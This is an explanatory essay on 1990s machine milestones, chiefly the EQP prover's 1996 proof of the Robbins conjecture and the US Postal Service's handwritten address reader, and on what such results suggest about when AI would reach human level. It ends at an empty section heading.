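# Machines that proved a theorem, sorted handwritten mail and painted in the 1990s, and what they showed about the timing of human-level AI

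## The milestones and the terms needed to judge them

A milestone here is the first documented time a machine performs a task that people had thought required human expertise. Computer programs reached several in the 1990s. One settled an algebra question that had been open for sixty years, another read handwritten addresses for the US Postal Service, and a third painted in colour before museum visitors. Game-playing programs beat the world champions at checkers, chess and Othello.

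Researchers already disagreed about how much such milestones revealed about when machines would match people more generally. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) took them as early signs that a long-stalled field was starting to move again, and expected cheap computers with the power of a human brain in the 2020s. He reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at this and found a few centuries more believable.

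### The central cases and their dates

The Robbins problem is whether three particular equations suffice to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins conjectured in the 1930s that they do, but could not prove it. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem without settling it. On October 10, 1996, a proof was found by EQP, William McCune's automated theorem prover (a program that searches for a formal proof of a statement from given axioms). *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the successful search took about 8 days on one processor.

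In the same months the Postal Service was trying out software that read handwritten addresses. The software found the address in an image of the envelope and turned it into a barcode for the sorting machines. When it failed, the image went to a remote encoding centre, where people typed in the address from a screen.

The painter Harold Cohen began writing AARON, a drawing program, in the early 1970s, and for years he coloured many of its drawings by hand. In the spring of 1995, The Computer Museum in Boston showed a version that did its own colouring. In an interview for the catalogue, *The Robotic Artist* (Cohen and Cohen, 1995), he described a small robot arm that moved over a large flat table, picked up brushes and cups, and worked the taps on bottles of dye. The machine made one original painting a day, according to the Computer History Museum's *Into the Archives* (2017).

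| Date | Program | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Chinook (checkers) | Jonathan Schaeffer's program at the University of Alberta overtakes the human world champion |
| April 1995 | AARON (painting) | Paints in colour before the public in Boston |
| October 1996 | EQP (algebra) | Proves the Robbins conjecture |
| Late 1996 | Postal address reader | Reads handwritten addresses at the first sites |
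| May 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | IBM's machine beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match |
| August 1997 | Logistello (Othello) | Michael Buro's program beats the world champion, Takeshi Murakami |

These successes are usually, but loosely, dated to the late 1990s. Chinook's rise dates from 1994 and AARON's paintings from 1995. None of these successes was early by the standards of the field's founders. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set a deadline for a computer to become chess champion, and Deep Blue won nearly thirty years after that deadline had passed.

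The postal date is the least certain of the six. Venu Govindaraju, whose group at the University at Buffalo developed the software, puts the start of machine reading in 1996 in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter* (2016). Brian Tanton, a vice president at the contractor, Lockheed Martin, wrote in the trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology that tests ran at 20 sites in late 1996 and the national roll-out followed during 1997. *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999) dates the launch to the weeks before Christmas 1997, closer to the end of that roll-out than the start. So 1996 is the date of first use, and general use came later. By Tanton's figures, the machines did not read half of all handwritten addresses until 1998.

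### Search, written rules and learning

These programs worked in three ways, often in combination.

A search program starts from a known position, applies the permitted moves, applies them again to the resulting positions, and continues until it reaches a goal or runs out of time. Deep Blue, for example, examined 200 million chess positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (single turns by one player). The possibilities multiply with each turn. With thirty legal moves per turn, four turns give 810,000 sequences, so a good search program needs a way to skip most of them.

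With written rules, an expert puts what he knows into the program piece by piece. McNeil recounts in *Harold Cohen's AARON* that Cohen gave AARON rules for the human figure one body part at a time, and used the nose to fix which way the head was turned. AARON's repertoire grew only when Cohen coded something new.

In machine learning, the programmer leaves many numerical settings open, and a procedure adjusts them until the program's answers on a set of examples match the correct ones. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes a digit reader trained this way on ZIP codes (US postal codes) from real mail.

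Few of these systems relied on a single method. Deep Blue's search depended on a library of openings and endings and on a formula for scoring positions, which its builders tuned with the help of grandmasters. The Bell Laboratories reader combined learned parts with classical ones. These combinations matter for timing because the methods improve at different rates. A faster computer immediately makes a search deeper, but it does little for written rules, which grow only as quickly as their author can write them. Learning also benefits from faster computers, given enough examples, and Moravec saw the balance moving towards it: programs for reading print used hand-built detectors for parts of letters at the end of the 1980s, and by the late 1990s the best of them learned everything from data.

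All six were narrow systems, meaning that each could do only the kind of task it was built for. EQP could work on other problems stated as equations, but it could not read the address on an envelope.

### Which people, how often, and with whose help

Human-level performance means doing a task as well as people do, but judging it requires specifying which people and what measure. Even on a simple task, that choice can decide whether a machine counts as human-level. *Human Performance in Recognition of Handwritten ZIP Codes from the CEDAR Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2008) sought a human benchmark for postal machines by showing four students the same 436 handwritten ZIP codes. The students misread 0.69%, 1.83%, 2.29% and 8.94% of them, an average of 3.44%. The researchers attributed the worst score to lapses of attention, and without that student the average fell to 1.61%.

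A machine that misreads 2% would beat the average of all four students but lose to the average of the three careful ones, and it would lose to the best student by a wide margin. Chaaban and Scheessele thought postal carriers might do better than students. The inattentive student arguably belongs in the sample, since people who read addresses for a whole shift also lose concentration. Either way, four students are too few to set a benchmark to within a percentage point.

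A human error rate also depends on the test material, not only on the people tested. In an earlier experiment, *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2007) found that people misread 2.37% of single digits from the mail. If mistakes on separate digits were independent, people would misread about 11% of five-digit codes at that rate, over three times the students' error rate on whole codes. A likely reason for the difference is that the single digits had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and were shown without neighbouring digits in the same handwriting.

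The date when machines matched human experts at checkers depends on which expert is the standard. Arthur Samuel's learning program beat Robert Nealey, a Connecticut champion, decades before Chinook. Machines therefore reached the milestone in 1994 if the standard is the world champion, but long before the 1990s if a state champion is enough. The average person would make no progress on the Robbins problem in algebra, so the only useful comparison is with specialists, who had also failed to solve it.

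A second ambiguity is whether a milestone requires one success or a reliable rate of success. One success is enough for a theorem, because a correct proof stays correct, but it doesn't show how many other open problems the same program could solve. Mail sorting needs two rates, which Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju define in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*. The encode rate is the share of letters whose address the machine turns into a barcode without human help, and the error rate is the share it encodes wrongly. The error rate can be a share of all letters or only of those encoded, and the second figure is higher unless the machine encodes every letter or makes no mistakes. To identify errors, they use people who read the same images with access to the postal databases. Two people can read each image, with a third settling disagreements.

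A machine can lower its error rate by refusing every doubtful letter, but this also lowers its encode rate and leaves most of the work to people. Reports from the time often don't make clear which rate they mean. A vendor told Saldarini that the software was accurate 30 to 40 percent of the time on handwritten addresses. That figure was almost certainly something close to the encode rate, since a machine that misdirected most of the letters it barcoded would have been worse than no machine.

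The milestones also differ in when people helped. For EQP and AARON, the help came beforehand. Steve Winker had shown by hand in the early 1980s that a certain simpler condition would be enough to settle the Robbins problem, and EQP derived that condition. Cohen wrote AARON's rules and prepared its equipment, and the program then produced whole paintings, according to Discover's *Artificial Genius*. For the mail, people helped afterwards, typing in what the machine could not read on each letter. Preparation like Cohen's serves any number of paintings, but typing grows with the volume of mail the machine cannot read, so a low encode rate leaves a large workforce in place.

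A small trial shows how much the verdict can vary. Associated Press employees addressed 20 letters by hand for the agency's February 1997 report *Computers Try to Read Handwriting*, and the Postal Service's machine sorted four of them correctly.

The machine passed if one success is enough. It even read a ZIP code for Lovington, Illinois, in which the first two digits touched the third. But it failed as a reliable reader, because it encoded only 20% of these letters and 10% to 14% of handwritten mail in service. The students' scores cover only ZIP codes, not street names, but nobody would say that a person who gave up on four out of five addresses could read them. The machine did even worse against trained postal workers, because they had to handle the letters it failed on.

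If human help is allowed, the machine passes again, because 22,000 workers were ready to key in whatever it left unread. But passing this way means very little, since a machine that read nothing would also pass with enough people to do the reading.

Comparing speed gives yet another answer. The computer went through its whole checklist in half a second. Chaaban and Scheessele cite a figure of about 800 letters an hour for a postal worker, or one every four and a half seconds. The comparison is rough, because the worker also handles the letter.

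### Computer speed in MIPS

Arguments in the 1990s about when human-level AI would arrive relied heavily on computer speed, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Moravec illustrated the scale with tasks: one MIPS is enough to follow a white line in live video, 100 will keep a vehicle on a road, and 1,000 should give a robot a coarse sense of the three-dimensional space around it.

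A low-end personal computer cost $1,000 in 1990 and ran at about 1 MIPS. The computing power a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, $1,000 would have bought roughly 40 to 250 MIPS by 1998. Researchers often had better machines. Moravec estimated that a single AI program had 30 MIPS available to it in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

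By his figures, EQP ran on an ordinary computer of 50 MIPS. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. A general-purpose computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would need roughly 3 million MIPS to match that speed. This rating applies only to chess, because Deep Blue used special chips for the task; as a general-purpose computer it managed about 1,000 MIPS. The two milestones came less than a year apart, but the machines' effective speeds differed 60,000-fold, which suggests that the computing power needed for one task is an unreliable guide to when machines will manage another.

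### The evidence on timing

Seven kinds of evidence bear on when machines reach human level, and they support different sorts of claim:

- A single checkable result, such as EQP's proof, fixes a date by which a machine could do one hard thing, without any indication of how often it could do the like.
- A system in daily service yields encode and error rates over millions of cases, from which one can time the climb from first use to reliable use.
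- Exhibited work can establish when a program's output was good enough to show in public, though without an agreed score nobody can say how far it stood from a human artist's.
- Contests date the moment when a machine passed the best person at one game under fixed rules.
- Extrapolation from computing power leads directly to a future date, provided that speed is what machines lack.
- The later history of each field shows how many years separated the first success from performance at the level of experts, and whether that gap was similar from one task to the next.
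- Old forecasts, set beside what happened, show how large the errors of informed people were and whether they ran early or late.

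## A single checkable result: the proof of the Robbins conjecture, 1996

### The problem

The Robbins problem uses two operations, x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". "And" needs no symbol, because "x and y" means the same as n(n(x) + n(y)). In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington presented three equations that together yield all of Boolean algebra. Two of them also hold for ordinary addition, where the order and grouping of the terms don't matter. The third was more complicated, and his student Robbins soon conjectured that a shorter equation could replace it.

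| Name | Equation |
|---|---|
| Commutativity | x + y = y + x |
| Associativity | (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) |
| Huntington's equation | n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x |
| Robbins's equation | n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x |

Robbins's equation has four negation signs, one fewer than Huntington's. A Robbins algebra is anything that satisfies the first two equations and Robbins's, so the question became whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean.

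The reverse is easy. Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's equation, and the check takes two lines:

1. n(x + y) means "neither x nor y", and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". One or the other holds exactly when x is false, so n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x).
2. Negating both sides gives n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = n(n(x)) = x.

Proving the conjecture meant deriving Huntington's equation from commutativity, associativity and Robbins's equation alone. A proof cannot use even familiar rules such as n(n(x)) = x and x + x = x without first deriving them. The only real tool is Robbins's equation, and substituting it into itself mostly produces longer equations, with no indication of which ones help with the proof.

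Looking for a counterexample was no easier. In his article *Robbins equation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, McCune notes that every finite Robbins algebra satisfies Huntington's equation, so a computer testing finite algebras one by one would never have found a counterexample. Any counterexample had to be infinite, perhaps something like the positive whole numbers, where adding one number to another always changes it. Defining n on those numbers so that Robbins's equation held would have disproved the conjecture.

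### Winker's conditions

Steve Winker heard of the problem from his adviser in 1979 and took it to Larry Wos, a mathematician at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, where McCune later wrote EQP. Wos suggested adding an assumption to Robbins's equation and checking whether the two together gave Boolean algebra. Winker asked what he would learn from this as a mathematician. Wos answered that he would learn nothing, but a gambler would learn a lot, according to Obermiller (1997), who profiled Wos for the University of Chicago's magazine. If many weak assumptions were enough, the conjecture was probably true.

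Argonne's provers easily dealt with the first assumptions, for instance that x + x = x for every x, or that some zero exists with x + 0 = x. Winker then looked for weaker ones. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, lists the three that mattered. A Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains

- some C with C + C = C, or
- some C and D with C + D = C, or
- some C and D with n(C + D) = n(C).

Each condition is weaker than the one above it. If C + C = C, then C + D = C holds with D equal to C, and if C + D = C, negating both sides gives n(C + D) = n(C). The first condition also explains why the conjecture holds for finite algebras. Repeatedly adding an element to itself in a finite algebra eventually produces no new sums, so some multiple of the element must stay the same when added to itself, and that multiple can serve as C.

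Winker proved by hand that the last two conditions suffice, using insight from prover searches. This changed the task considerably, because Huntington's equation has to hold for every x and y, while Winker's conditions require only one suitable pair of elements anywhere in the algebra. Still, by McCune's account, nobody made significant mathematical progress on the problem between Winker's work in the early 1980s and October 1996.

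### How EQP searched

McCune wrote EQP in the early 1990s. It resembles Otter, his better-known and more general prover, but it handles only equations.

EQP works by refutation, which means it assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose EQP is given that x + x = x for every x and must show that C + D = C for some C and D. It assumes instead that x + y differs from x for every x and y. Setting y equal to x then gives that x + x differs from x, which contradicts the given fact, so the goal holds with D equal to C. For the Robbins problem, McCune gave EQP Robbins's equation and the claim that n(x + y) always differs from n(x). The search would end once EQP derived any equation of the form n(C + D) = n(C).

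New equations come from paramodulation, which uses one equation to replace part of another, after choosing values for the variables that make that part match one side of the first equation. Logicians call the search for these values unification. Two made-up equations, x + n(x) = 1 and n(c + y) + y = d, show how this works. The piece c + y matches x + n(x) if x is c and y is n(c). With those values the second equation reads n(c + n(c)) + n(c) = d, and replacing c + n(c) by 1 gives n(1) + n(c) = d.

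Paramodulation dates from the 1960s, and *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation* (Bonacina, 2022) credits it to Wos. Joe Hurd explained in an Oxford lecture, *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, that McCune needed three refinements of it.

One of them, demodulation, also comes from Wos. It uses an equation in one direction only, to shorten expressions. Given n(n(x)) = x, the program rewrites n(n(a + b)) + c as a + b + c and discards the longer form, while paramodulation would have kept both. The left side must be longer than the right, and no variable may appear more often on the right than on the left. Without the second rule, an equation could lengthen some expressions. For example, n(n(n(x))) = x + x has four symbols on the left and three on the right, but if x stands for a + b + c, the left side has eight symbols and the right side eleven.

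The basic strategy avoids doing the same work twice. Suppose f(x) = h(x), and the program has a statement about f(g(y)). It can replace f with h to get the same statement about h(g(y)). If it also has g(a) = b, it could then derive a statement about h(b). But it could reach the same result by first putting b into f(g(y)) and then replacing f with h. EQP therefore does not replace any term, such as g(y) here, that entered an equation only because an earlier step substituted it for a variable.

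The third refinement builds commutativity and associativity into the matching. A sum of four different terms can be ordered and bracketed in 120 ways, and a program that treats the two laws as ordinary equations can waste time deriving one arrangement from another. EQP stores a single standard form for all of them. In Hurd's example, f(x) + c + h(x) and h(c) + c + f(y) do not match term by term, but they do match if order is ignored and x and y both equal c.

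The drawback of this refinement is that two sums can now match in a great many ways. For x + x + x and y + z + u + v, Hurd gives 1,044,569 of them. Each part of x occurs three times on the left, and its three copies must be distributed among y, z, u and v. There are 20 ways to do this: all three to y, two to y and one to z, and so on. A match is any selection from these 20 ways, with a separate part of x for each, that leaves none of the four variables empty. There are 1,048,576 selections (2 to the power 20), and 4,007 of them leave a variable empty.

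EQP uses a restriction called super-0, which keeps only the simplest matches. In this example, those are the selections from which nothing can be dropped without leaving a variable empty. In one of them, x is a + b, the variables y, z and u get one a each, and v gets all three copies of b. Only 139 selections qualify, so super-0 discards more than 99.9% of the matches. It may also discard every route to a proof, so a failed search doesn't show that no proof exists. Any proof found under the restriction is still valid.

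### A step from the proof

A real step shows how these parts fit together. Wampler-Doty (2026), in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, gives a machine-checked version that follows a 2003 paper by Allen Mann. It begins by combining Robbins's equation with itself. Write the equation twice, with different letters:

n(n(a + b) + n(a + n(b))) = a

n(n(y + x) + n(y + n(x))) = y

The piece n(a + n(b)) in the first line matches the whole left side of the second if a is n(y + x) and b is y + n(x). Since that left side equals y, the piece can be replaced by y, and the first line becomes

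n(n(n(x + y) + n(x) + y) + y) = n(x + y).

Because order does not matter, a could just as well be n(y + n(x)), with b equal to y + x, and this gives a second new equation. After nine more intermediate equations, the chain arrives at

(x + x) + n(n(x + x + x) + x) = x + x.

This is C + D = C, with x + x as C and the rest as D, so Winker's condition holds and every Robbins algebra is Boolean.

Each step is elementary, but the route is hard to see in advance. One of the intermediate equations has four variables and eleven negation signs, compared with four negation signs in Robbins's equation, and the expressions then shrink again. A search that discarded all long equations would have missed this route, but keeping every equation would have left too many to process. For much of 1996, McCune worked on finding a workable balance.

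### The run and the check

EQP's successful run took eight days on an IBM RS/6000 processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. The program set aside every equation above a size limit of 70. The run was the last of fourteen searches, each lasting several days, which together took about five weeks of processor time.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which supported the project, later said the work used several workstations and spare time on small computers around the world. But McCune recorded using a single processor, and his account is more credible because he ran the program.

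McCune accepted that people would be suspicious of a proof from a program, so he separated finding a proof from checking it. A prover can write out a proof object, a record of the proof detailed enough for a very simple second program to verify, and people can read that program to satisfy themselves that it is sound. EQP could not yet write proof objects, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter, which treats commutativity and associativity as ordinary equations, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter wrote the proof object, and the simple program verified it. McCune had Winker's lemmas checked in the same way.

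People also checked the proof by hand, which was feasible because it was short (DOE counts 15 steps). The best-known earlier computer proof, of the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, had relied on special-purpose software to work through a mass of separate cases. A sceptic could check the Robbins proof step by step without trusting the eight-day search that found it. None of the other milestones of the 1990s can be verified so completely, and this is the proof's greatest strength as evidence.

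### How automatic it was

In a conference paper quoted in Marciszewski's *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (1997), McCune used the word "automatic" only in the sense that the user did not know the solution. He wrote that it was not "a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, watching the output and adjusting the settings between runs, until the search behaved well.

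The settings decided whether EQP used super-0 and the basic strategy, how long an equation could be, and how it chose which equations to combine next. None of them contained any part of the solution, and EQP found the proof without help. But McCune had to find out how to make it search well. For example, he chose the length limit, which determined which equations EQP would ever consider, after seeing how other searches had gone.

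The choice of target was a larger contribution. EQP aimed at n(C + D) = n(C) because Winker had shown, more than a decade before, that this would be enough. Arguably, though, the program did not need his result. *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997) reports that EQP proved two of the Robbins lemmas itself, and McCune believed these were the first computer proofs of them. *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, McCune's journal version of the solution, does not use the lemma about n(C + D) = n(C). A single search there produced both C + D = C and Huntington's equation, so in principle Winker's conditions could be left out.

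This reply has some force, but all these direct derivations of Huntington's equation came after the first success. By then McCune knew that a proof existed and roughly which settings worked. We can't know whether he would have kept going through fourteen searches aimed at Huntington's equation without Winker's evidence that the conjecture was probably true.

People also put a good deal of work into the program. Wos told Obermiller that faster computers had helped, but far less than better program design by McCune and his colleague Ross Overbeek. In the 1970s, after months without progress on a question in algebra, Wos woke up one morning with a new kind of arithmetic that cut the time for some problems from nine and a half hours to five minutes, a gain of over a hundredfold on the same kind of machine. This matters for Moravec's use of EQP in his argument from computing power, because such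 gains come when somebody has an idea and don't follow a steady trend.

### Creative, or brute force?

Obermiller reported that some people described the problem as "creatively solved". Wos called the result a sign of reasoning power and thought it a far bigger deal than a computer beating a chess champion. He argued that a chess program solves one small problem when it picks a move, while EQP had sorted through millions of possibilities over eight days. But Deep Blue also sorted through millions of possibilities, in less than a second, so this contrast with chess doesn't work. A better reason for ranking the proof higher is that nobody knew the answer beforehand and anyone has been able to use it since.

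McCune made smaller claims. Hurd quotes him describing the computer as "just another colleague", and one that was often no help. His group also posted *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* after the newspaper covered the proof in December 1996. Most of the corrections are small, but the group also disputed the newspaper's statement that conjectures previously proved by computer were easy to prove. It said many of those proofs had been quite difficult and pointed to a list of them. It added that the theorem had a few theoretical applications but no practical ones it knew of. So the people with the most to gain from a story of sudden breakthrough described the proof as one result in a series.

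The opposing view appeared within a week, when Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reposted an earlier essay of his about chess to a mathematics newsgroup, remarking that the Robbins proof called for nothing new. He argued that a proof matters for the ideas it brings with it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was important because mathematicians could apply its methods elsewhere, whereas the computer proof of the four-colour theorem showed only that the theorem is true. As an example of what provers could not do, Dubuque gave Nathan Jacobson's theorem about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication. The theorem says that if every element x of a ring equals some higher power of itself, the order of multiplication never matters. Provers could handle particular small powers, but the general statement, which Jacobson had derived from a deep theory of how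 rings are built, seemed far out of reach.

The phrase "brute force" describes EQP poorly. The program did not check every case, since there are infinitely many, and it succeeded because McCune had found ways to ignore most of what it could have derived. Its output was a short argument that people could follow line by line. Dubuque was largely right about insight, though. McCune himself wrote in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics that mathematicians and logicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully and gained little insight into the nature of the problem. He added that all proofs known by 2000 were based on EQP's.

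Several researchers tried to simplify the proof, explain it or restate it in another form. Ingo Dahn published a simplified version in 1998. Fitelson, in *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, used a second program to help follow the proof. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, rewrote Boolean algebra in a different notation and argued that this allowed people to fill in the computer's proof and understand it. Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, combined results by McCune, Huntington and Dahn in a version for the proof-checking system Mizar. Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, used Otter to derive Huntington's equation in one continuous proof instead of the usual sequence of lemmas.

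Wampler-Doty's version shows how readable the argument has become. After the equation of the form C + D = C, Wampler-Doty finds an element that stays the same when added to itself. From this element Wampler-Doty builds a zero, then shows that x + x = x for every x, then that n(n(x)) = x, and then derives Huntington's equation. A student could follow this order and see what each stage is for. Anyone can confirm that the opening chain of equations works, but it is still unclear from the proof why one would think of trying it.

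Neither label is much evidence about timing. Wos, the most enthusiastic of those involved, did not think the proof brought a human-like machine any closer. When Obermiller asked him whether something like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, might arrive soon, he was doubtful. He expected automated reasoning to achieve more than artificial intelligence, and sooner, because it was not an attempt to imitate the human mind.

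### How typical the proof was

Argonne National Laboratory's list of results includes open questions that provers helped answer before the Robbins proof. Hurd describes the Robbins proof as the first case where a computer found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, but the earlier results make this hard to accept without qualification. In 1981 Winker, Wos and their colleague Ewing Lusk used a prover to answer an open question about semigroups (sets with one associative operation) by searching for an example with the right properties. It found four, each with seven elements. Two years later an Argonne team reported on a branch of logic whose only connective is "if and only if". Nobody had known whether any of seven formulas could yield all the rest of that logic by itself, and a prover showed that two of them could.

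If the milestone is a program settling an open question in mathematics, it was therefore reached in the early 1980s. The 1996 date is right only if the question must be one that well-known mathematicians had tried hard to answer. As with checkers, the date depends on how the milestone is worded, and here the two wordings give dates about fifteen years apart.

Argonne's list also shows how provers and people usually divided the work. Several entries concern single axioms, meaning one equation or formula from which a whole theory follows.

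| Question | What the prover did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Seven candidate axioms in the logic of "if and only if" | Proved that two were strong enough | Showed that four were too weak, mostly by hand, with insight from failed searches |
| Single axioms for groups in which any element multiplied by itself n times gives the identity | Found axioms for n = 3, 5 and 7 | Noticed the pattern and proved it for every odd n |
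| Whether certain families of groups have sets of n axioms that are unchanged when written backwards | Proved the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 | Proposed the general form and proved the rest by induction |
| Single axioms for group theory written without an equals sign | Searched for a proof from each of tens of thousands of candidates | Built the sets of candidates |

In two of these rows, the prover settled particular cases and people supplied the general statement. Dubuque had described this limit using Jacobson's theorem. The Robbins problem suited EQP unusually well because it consists of a few short equations, it covers all algebras at once rather than a separate case for each number n, and Winker had already reduced it to finding a single pair of elements.

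Mathematicians who had not built the provers could also get results from them. Ken Kunen studied single axioms for groups with Otter and with programs that search for finite counterexamples. *Ken Kunen* (2011), an account of his work in algebra, presents these tools as central to his approach. Kunen showed that McCune's axioms were the shortest possible, and found a single axiom with only three variables, which refuted a conjecture by the algebraist B. H. Neumann. So by the 1990s provers could answer new questions of this type, and their success did not depend on one lucky run or one skilled operator.

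The success rate of such attempts is much harder to establish. A list of new results mostly leaves out the questions on which a prover ran for weeks and produced nothing, although Argonne's list includes a note that even values of n were much harder than odd ones. A contest that Overbeek proposed is a better source, because it had a fixed set of problems and entrants could not adjust the program for each one. In *An Entry in the 1992 Overbeek Theorem-Proving Contest*, Lusk and McCune report that Otter proved five of the ten theorems about equations, including Winker's lemma about C + C = C, and failed on the other five.

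The success rate of five out of ten applies only to one set of problems chosen for a contest, under a rule that McCune's approach in 1996 would have broken. There is no comparable figure for open questions with a person adjusting the settings. McCune had told Wos in September 1996 that he thought they could solve the Robbins problem, yet he was as amazed as anyone when the proof appeared, and his chapter introducing EQP went to press describing the problem as still open. A mathematician with another unsolved question about equations in 1997 would have had good reason to try EQP but very little basis for guessing whether it would work.

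## A system in daily service: reading handwritten addresses on mail

EQP needed to succeed only once, but a machine that reads addresses has to work on millions of envelopes a day, in anybody's handwriting. Its failures also have a known cost, because the US Postal Service (USPS) paid people to read the addresses that the machines could not.

Machines had sorted letters with printed addresses since the mid-1960s. *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* (Srihari and Setlur) gives two reasons why the mail suited further automation. Addresses follow a fairly fixed pattern, and with so much mail, even a small improvement saves a lot of money. Sargur Srihari led the Center of Excellence for Document Analysis and Recognition (CEDAR), the University at Buffalo laboratory that wrote the Postal Service's first successful software for reading handwritten addresses.

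### The route of one envelope

Suppose someone posts a hand-addressed birthday card in 1997. At the sorting plant, a facer-canceler turns it the right way round and postmarks the stamp. The machine sorts letters into three groups, which are those with addresses that look machine-readable, those that already have a barcode, and the rest, which USPS staff usually call script. The card is script, so the machine takes a picture of it. The card gets an identification code on the back and waits in a tray while the picture goes to the remote computer reader, a bank of computers that tries to work out the address.

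The program first has to find the address among the postmark, the return address and any decoration. "You would be surprised where you find the address on some mail," Postal Service manager Edward Kubert told Mayer in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. The program then separates the address into lines. Next, according to a mail-reading patent listed by USPTO.report, it cuts printed lines into characters but looks for whole words in script.

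Numbers are the easiest part of a handwritten address to read, because there are only ten digits and people usually write them separately. The program therefore reads the ZIP code and street number first and looks them up in the Postal Service's address database. This produces the lexicon, here a list of the streets in that ZIP code that have a house with that number. The program then only has to pick the street on the list that best fits the handwriting.

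Some invented numbers show how much this helps. The card is addressed to 218 Maple Avenue. Suppose the country has a million different street names, and each wrong name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the handwriting at least as well as "Maple" does.

| What the program knows | Streets on the list | Wrong streets expected to fit as well | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Practically certain |
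| The ZIP code | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| The ZIP code and the street number | 12 | 0.01 | 1% |

The program is no better at reading words in the last row than in the first, but seven or eight easy digits let it solve an otherwise hopeless problem about 99% of the time.

The list can also help the program read a doubtful digit. If the last digit of the ZIP code could be a 3 or an 8, the program can fetch both lists, say 12 streets from one area and 9 from the other. The chance of a false match rises only to 2%. If Maple Avenue is on the first list and nothing on the second looks like it, the digit is a 3.

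Real street names are harder to match than this suggests, because the program is much more likely to confuse "Maple" with "Marble" than with "Washington". A confident mistake in the ZIP code is worse, because the right street may be missing from the list, and then even the best match will be wrong. The program therefore needs a minimum score below which it rejects the letter.

Matching the street name is also difficult because cursive letters run together. A program that cuts a word into letters before it knows the word will often cut in the wrong places. A common solution is to make too many cuts and then fit the pieces to each name on the list. Suppose the program has cut the word "Elm" into five pieces. Kept in order, they can form three letters in six ways, for example two pieces for the E, one for the l and two for the m. The program scores each way by how much the parts look like those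 letters, and keeps the best score. It then does the same for "Oak" and every other name on the list. The program only has to judge how well a squiggle matches a given letter, such as m, instead of choosing among all 26.

If one street is clearly the best match, the program converts the full address into an eleven-digit code: the five-digit ZIP code, four digits for a smaller area and two for the delivery point. If not, the picture goes by telephone line to a remote encoding centre, where a typist takes over. About half an hour after the first sort, a second machine reads the identification code on the back of the card, looks up the answer and sprays on the barcode.

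The delay let the reader try several slow methods on the same address, because it did not have to keep pace with a sorting machine. By the mid-2000s it could read each address in under a fifth of a second and no longer needed the delay.

### The digit readers

This method depends on reading the digits correctly, and by the end of the 1980s programs had learned to do that from examples. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network on digits from real envelopes. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. After each example, the training procedure, back-propagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and changes each one slightly to reduce it.

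LeCun and colleagues heavily restricted the network's design to suit the task. Each unit in the first layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units covering different patches share the same weights. A detector for a slanting stroke, for example, therefore works anywhere in the image, and the network has far fewer weights to learn. The last layer has one output for each digit. When no output is clearly higher than the others, the program can leave the image unclassified.

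The digits came from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office, and LeCun and colleagues describe a great variety of writers, pens and levels of care. This variety made the digits a harder test than the characters the laboratory had used earlier, which friends of the researchers wrote neatly in boxes. Programs soon scored above 99% on those earlier characters.

| | Handwritten digits | Printed digits |
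|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,291 | 2,549 |
| Testing | 2,007 | 700 |

The network had a 1% error rate on the ZIP code digits when it rejected about 9% of them, or roughly 20 errors and 180 rejections on the 2,007 handwritten test digits. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* gives a 95% success rate on the same digits, presumably with no rejections, although it wrongly describes them as whole ZIP codes. That would be a 5% error rate, about twice the 2.37% that Chaaban and Scheessele measured for people reading single digits from the mail.

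Small error rates add up over the five digits of a ZIP code. If refusals and errors were independent across digits, the network would accept all five digits in only 62% of codes, and about 5% of those codes would contain a mistake. The 62% figure is probably too pessimistic, because untidy digits tend to appear on the same envelope. Even so, a digit reader this good needed outside checks, such as a match with a real street, before anyone could rely on it to send a letter.

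Some digits in both sets were ambiguous or mislabeled, as LeCun and colleagues acknowledge, so even an ideal reader could not have scored 100% on the test. But the test was easier than reading whole envelopes, because others had already found the ZIP codes and made a first attempt at separating the digits. In a sorting plant, a mistake in either step would spoil the reading before the network began.

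### From trials to a national system

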